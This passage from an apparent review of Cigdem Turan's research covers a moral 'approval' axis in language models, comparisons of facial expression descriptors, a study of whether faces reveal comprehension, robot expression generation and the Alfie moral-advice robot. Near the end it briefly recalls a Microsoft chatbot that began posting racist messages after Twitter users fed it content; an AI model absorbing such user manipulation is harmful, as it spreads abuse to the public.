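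These results do not directly contradict the single axis from 2021. The directions for moral foundations show what a text is about, such as harm or loyalty. MoralDirection was meant to show whether an action is acceptable, and a model could well represent both.

It is harder to tell whether MoralDirection's axis is specifically moral. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this in 14 models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, using pairs of phrases that differed in one respect. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others concerned prudence, etiquette, taste or the use of evidence, and others described good and bad things or situations without judging anyone's conduct.

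In all 14 models, a direction computed from non-moral judgements of conduct shifted every kind of judgement, including moral ones. Its cosine similarity to the direction computed from moral pairs alone was 0.72 to 0.94. The models contained information about which standard was involved, and when prompted to name it, they agreed with human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. But when the researchers disturbed this information in eight of the models, moral judgements weakened by only 2% to 11% in most cases.

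Liga and colleagues did not test BERT, so applying their result to MoralDirection is an inference. It is reasonable because the Darmstadt team also built their axis by contrasting good and bad actions, without using non-moral judgements as a control. The axis probably measures approval in general, not just moral approval. That would explain why it separates "kill people" from "kill time" so well, and it fits the earlier suspicion that the verb scores partly reflect pleasantness.

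## Experiments with faces and robots

Most of Turan's papers are about faces or robots. Turan started with faces in Hong Kong, first trying to make computers better at recognising expressions and then testing whether a face also shows understanding. The later robot research at Darmstadt drew on both lines of work.

### Comparing 27 ways to describe a face

A program that recognises facial expressions needs a descriptor, which is a rule for turning a face image into numbers. Researchers had tested the many existing descriptors on different databases, with different image preparation and scoring, so the results were hard to compare. Turan and Lam tested 27 descriptors under the same conditions in *Histogram-based Local Descriptors for Facial Expression Recognition (FER)* (2018).

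The local binary pattern (LBP), one of the most widely used methods, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, writing 1 for a neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 90 and its neighbours, in order, have 100, 95, 80, 70, 60, 85, 92 and 110. The code is 11000011, or 195 in decimal. The program divides the face into a grid, counts how often each code occurs in each cell, and joins the counts into one long list. Brightening the whole image evenly leaves the codes unchanged.

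Other descriptors use measurements derived from raw brightness. Local phase quantization (LPQ) treats each small patch as a sum of waves and records the waves' positions, which helps with blurred images. LGBPHS first applies Gabor filters, which pick out edges of a particular size and direction. The Weber local descriptor (WLD) measures changes in brightness relative to the starting level.

Turan and Lam used four databases:

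- CK+ has 593 video sequences of 123 people posing expressions, 327 of them labelled.
- JAFFE has 213 posed images of 10 Japanese women.
- TFEID has 268 posed images of 40 Taiwanese people.
- BAUM-2, the database that Turan helped to build in Istanbul, takes its clips from films, so the lighting, the angle of the head and the actors' ages vary. The study used 1,057 still images of 250 people from it.

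The team varied the image size from 50×50 to 150×150 pixels and the grid from 3×3 to 11×11 cells. In the main tests, a nearest-neighbour classifier gave each new face the label of the most similar training face. The table shows the percentage of expressions classified correctly with four of the descriptors, each at its best combination of image size and grid. The last column is from a separate test that used only the eyes and mouth.

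| Descriptor | CK+ | BAUM-2 | JAFFE, new people | JAFFE, random split | Trained on CK+, tested on JAFFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBP | 95.3 | 59.5 | 65.7 | 93.4 | 21.7 |
| LPQ | 94.4 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 93.4 | 19.6 |
| LGBPHS | 95.3 | 62.4 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 18.5 |
| WLD | 95.9 | 58.8 | 69.0 | 96.2 | 15.8 |

Turan and Lam recommended LPQ as the best compromise between accuracy, amount of computation and length of the list of numbers it produces. LGBPHS was about as accurate but slower. On CK+, the ten leading descriptors all scored between 94% and 96%, and each score was the best of up to 12 combinations, so their exact order means little. LPQ's advantage is clearer on poor images. With the smallest film images, it got 56% right, against 48% for LBP and 30% for WLD.

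Accuracy depended much more on the test than on the descriptor. On JAFFE, LPQ's accuracy was 93% with a random split of the images, but 70% when the training images included none of the woman in the test image. JAFFE has about 21 images of each woman, so a random split lets the program match a face to another picture of the same person. Accuracy was also far lower on film images than on posed ones.

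Changing databases had the largest effect. Descriptors that scored about 95% within CK+ scored between 16% and 30% when the program was trained on CK+ and tested on JAFFE. Random guessing among six expressions would score about 17%. The program had evidently learned a good deal about the particular photographs and people in CK+ as well as about expressions.

The study also compared LPQ with seven deep learning systems, which learn their own descriptors from images. The comparison lists LPQ's score on CK+ as 95.9%, but in the detailed results that score belongs to WLD, and LPQ reaches at most 94.9%. With either score, LPQ ranks above three of the systems and below the other four, the best of which reached 98.6%.

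### Other methods from the doctorate

Two earlier methods in Turan's thesis combine several sources of information about a face. The 2014 method first classifies an expression from the eyes and mouth together. If the classifier's confidence is low, a second stage uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of eye measurements and mouth measurements that rise and fall together. The 2015 method picks the best two of four descriptors for each expression, because the best descriptor for one expression may not be the best for another.

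Turan, Lam and He then developed a way to compress the long lists of numbers, presented in *Soft Locality Preserving Map (SLPM) for Facial Expression Recognition* (2018). SLPM keeps images of the same expression close together and images of different expressions apart. An adjustable setting limits how tightly it groups the images, to keep the program from fitting only its training images. With LPQ and a nearest-neighbour classifier, SLPM beat the best competing method on all four databases by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

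*Subspace learning for facial expression recognition* (Turan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), one of Turan's few later publications on face recognition, adapts SLPM for training deep neural networks. The article gives both Hong Kong and Darmstadt as Turan's affiliations, and dblp does not list the article.

### Can a face show understanding?

For the Facial Expressions of Comprehension study, Turan, Neergaard and Lam recorded 44 people, aged 20 to 37 and of 16 nationalities, as they judged 100 general-knowledge statements. Half the statements were easy, such as "An apple is larger than a grape", and half were so obscure that most people would have to guess, such as "Diet Coke was invented in 1970". Half of each group were true. The team had chosen the statements from 240 candidates by testing their difficulty on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

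Participants read each statement in three parts, pressing the space bar to continue. They then clicked "True" or "False", and the screen showed whether they were right. They got 89% of the easy statements right and 51% of the obscure ones, so the statements separated knowing from guessing well. A Kinect camera filmed them and tracked 17 facial movements, such as opening the jaw or closing an eye. The database has 3,576 clips, averaging about nine seconds each.

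To measure reactions to the feedback, the team introduced "event-related intensities", modelled on a method for studying brain signals. For each facial movement, they averaged its strength over the f video frames just before the feedback and subtracted this average from every later value:

change(t) = x(t) − (1/f) · (sum of x over the f frames before the feedback).

If an eye-closing measurement averages 0.2 before the feedback and reaches 0.5 afterwards, the change is 0.3. Subtracting the average removes differences in people's resting expressions.

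In clips without talking, people's upper faces moved differently after "incorrect" feedback than after "correct" feedback (t = −11.9, where values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to arise by chance). The largest difference was in the eyes, which closed less after "incorrect". The difficulty of the statement had little effect, which suggests that people reacted to being wrong in much the same way whether or not they had been guessing.

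This result concerns a reaction to success or failure rather than understanding. To look for signs of understanding, the team trained classifiers on the moments before the feedback. One task was to tell whether a person knew the answer or was guessing. Another was to tell whether the statement was true or false, using only easy statements that the person had judged correctly.

The team reported these results in a conference paper by Turan, Wang and colleagues, *Facial Expressions of Sentence Comprehension* (2018), and in the thesis. Both give the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows AUCs for the eyes and mouth together. "SVM" stands for support vector machine, a standard classifier.

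| Task and stage | Conference, random forest | Conference, SVM | Thesis, SVM | Thesis, SVM with Kinect data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing or guessing, while reading | 57 | 28 | 55 | 60 |
| Knowing or guessing, while answering | 57 | 38 | 63 | 65 |
| True or false, while reading | 49 | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| True or false, while answering | 47 | 48 | 80 | 81 |

The evidence that a face shows whether someone knows an answer is weak. Even the best result, 65%, is closer to guessing than to reliable detection. Judging by the published examples, the statements that required guessing also often contained names and dates, so the classifier may have partly detected the effort of reading them.

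The classifier may have reached 81% for true and false statements simply by detecting where people were looking. This test included only correct judgements, so everyone who saw a true statement clicked "True" and everyone who saw a false one clicked "False". If the two words were always in the same places on the screen, the direction of people's gaze could have been enough to tell the answers apart. This would explain why the classifier did no better than chance while people were reading. In the conference paper, too, data from the eyes alone gave 79% while people were answering.

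The results also changed greatly between the two accounts. The SVM's result for true and false statements during answering rose from 48% to 80% with the same type of facial measurement. The accounts differ slightly in how they crop the faces and how many clips they use, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the increase.

The conference paper's SVM also scored well below 50% on knowing and guessing, although a classifier that has learned nothing should score about 50%. Turan and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, or learning accidental details of the training data. The testing procedure may also have contributed, because removing one clip at a time for testing leaves slightly more training examples of the opposite kind, which can push a weak classifier towards the wrong answer.

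The team had to train a separate classifier for each participant. When they tried to find a pattern common to everyone, the clips grouped by person rather than by whether the person knew the answer. A teaching program using this method would therefore need labelled recordings of each new student. In the thesis, Turan proposed repeating the experiment with native speakers of one language and adding eye tracking or brain recordings.

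*Facial Expressions of Comprehension (FEC)*, the 2022 journal version by Turan, Neergaard and Lam, used a more flexible statistical model for the reactions to feedback. It described facial movements as "promising" for understanding emotional and cognitive states. The thesis results support that description well for reactions to being right or wrong, but much less for comprehension itself.

### Robots that make faces and read them

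At Darmstadt, Turan worked on making a robot's face show a chosen expression, the reverse of expression recognition. *ExGenNet* (2021), by Niyati Rawal, Koert, Turan, Kersting and two others, describes a method that uses two neural networks to find settings for the joints in the robot's face. The first, a generator, takes a set of joint positions and draws a simplified image of the resulting facial features. The second classifies that image as angry, happy, neutral, sad or surprised.

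The program then compares the classifier's verdict with the intended expression using cross-entropy loss. For a single image this is

loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended expression. If the robot should look happy and the classifier gives "happy" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. The program traces the loss back through both networks to work out how to change each joint, and repeats the process to reduce the loss. It also searches a grid of joint positions for the lowest loss overall.

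The program needs the generator because it cannot trace a calculation through a physical robot. The method finds a range of suitable positions for each expression, so a robot need not smile the same way every time. But it looks for faces that a classifier labels as the intended expression, and Turan's earlier results across databases show that classifiers can do badly on unfamiliar faces. A separate test is therefore needed to find out whether people recognise the expressions.

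In 2022, Lisa Scherf, Turan and Koert studied how robots can learn from unreliable human advice. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring rewards. A person can speed this up by suggesting actions, but bad suggestions can slow it down. The program therefore estimates how much to trust the advice in each situation, since a person may know some parts of a task better than others.

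It bases this estimate on whether the person's advice is consistent, whether the advice looks good in hindsight, and whether the person's behaviour suggests uncertainty. The signs of uncertainty include response times and facial movements, so this directly applies the idea behind the Hong Kong experiment. The results for telling knowing from guessing by the face were weak, so it seems sensible to consider the quality of the advice as well.

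### Alfie, the robot that answers moral questions

Alfie combined Turan's work on faces and on language models. It runs on a Furhat robot, a commercial talking robot with a customisable human face. Turan, Schramowski and colleagues demonstrated it at an online conference in October 2020. Turan and Schramowski contributed equally to the two-page paper, *Alfie* (2020), and four other people programmed Alfie's initial version.

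A user asks a question in a fixed form, such as "Should I …?" or "Is it okay to …?". The robot turns the speech into text and sends it to a server, which computes a moral score from sentence embeddings using the method from the 2019 BERT preprint. A score from −1 to −0.1 produces "no", a score from 0.1 to 1 produces "yes", and a score in between produces a neutral answer.

The server also compares the question's embedding with those of eight emotions, including joy, fear and disgust. The closest emotion sets Alfie's facial expression and the pitch and speed of its voice, and the robot moves its head to match its answer. This makes the conversation livelier, but it may also make the answer seem more considered than it is. With Alfie's thresholds, for example, the 2021 study's score for "eating meat" would produce a plain "no", although most of the people surveyed online disagreed.

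Alfie sometimes asks whether the user agrees with its answer, and it saves the reply. In a training mode, it asks the user many moral questions. Turan and colleagues proposed using the replies to retrain the scoring system, either later or during the conversation. They also hoped to have Alfie explain its answers and detect disagreement from people's gaze, movements and facial expressions, citing the comprehension study as a model.

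The paper describes how Alfie collects corrections but does not report a user study or show that corrections improved Alfie's scores. It also does not explain what Alfie should do when users disagree or give it bad advice. This is a serious gap because a robot that accepts moral corrections from anyone could go wrong in the same way as the Microsoft chatbot that the paper cites as an example to avoid. That chatbot began posting racist messages after many exchanges with Twitter users. The later research on unreliable advice deals with a related problem, but its method can check advice against rewards, which are not available for moral questions.

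Alfie also appeared in an exhibition at the city museum in Worms, Germany, for the 500th anniversary of Martin Luther's refusal to recant his writings there in 1521. According to Furhat Robotics' *Providing moral guidance with a robot*, the exhibition traced the idea of freedom of conscience through history. Alfie stood at the end of the timeline, representing the present and possible future of moral decision-making. Visitors could ask it questions. For example, it answered "no" to "Should I kill someone?" and "yes" to "Should I kill time?"

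The robot's maker attributes Alfie to "the research group around Dr. Cigdem Turan", which suggests that Turan was the project's main public representative. But the maker's account is a promotional customer story, and it does not report how many visitors used Alfie, how often they disagreed with it or whether it learned from them.
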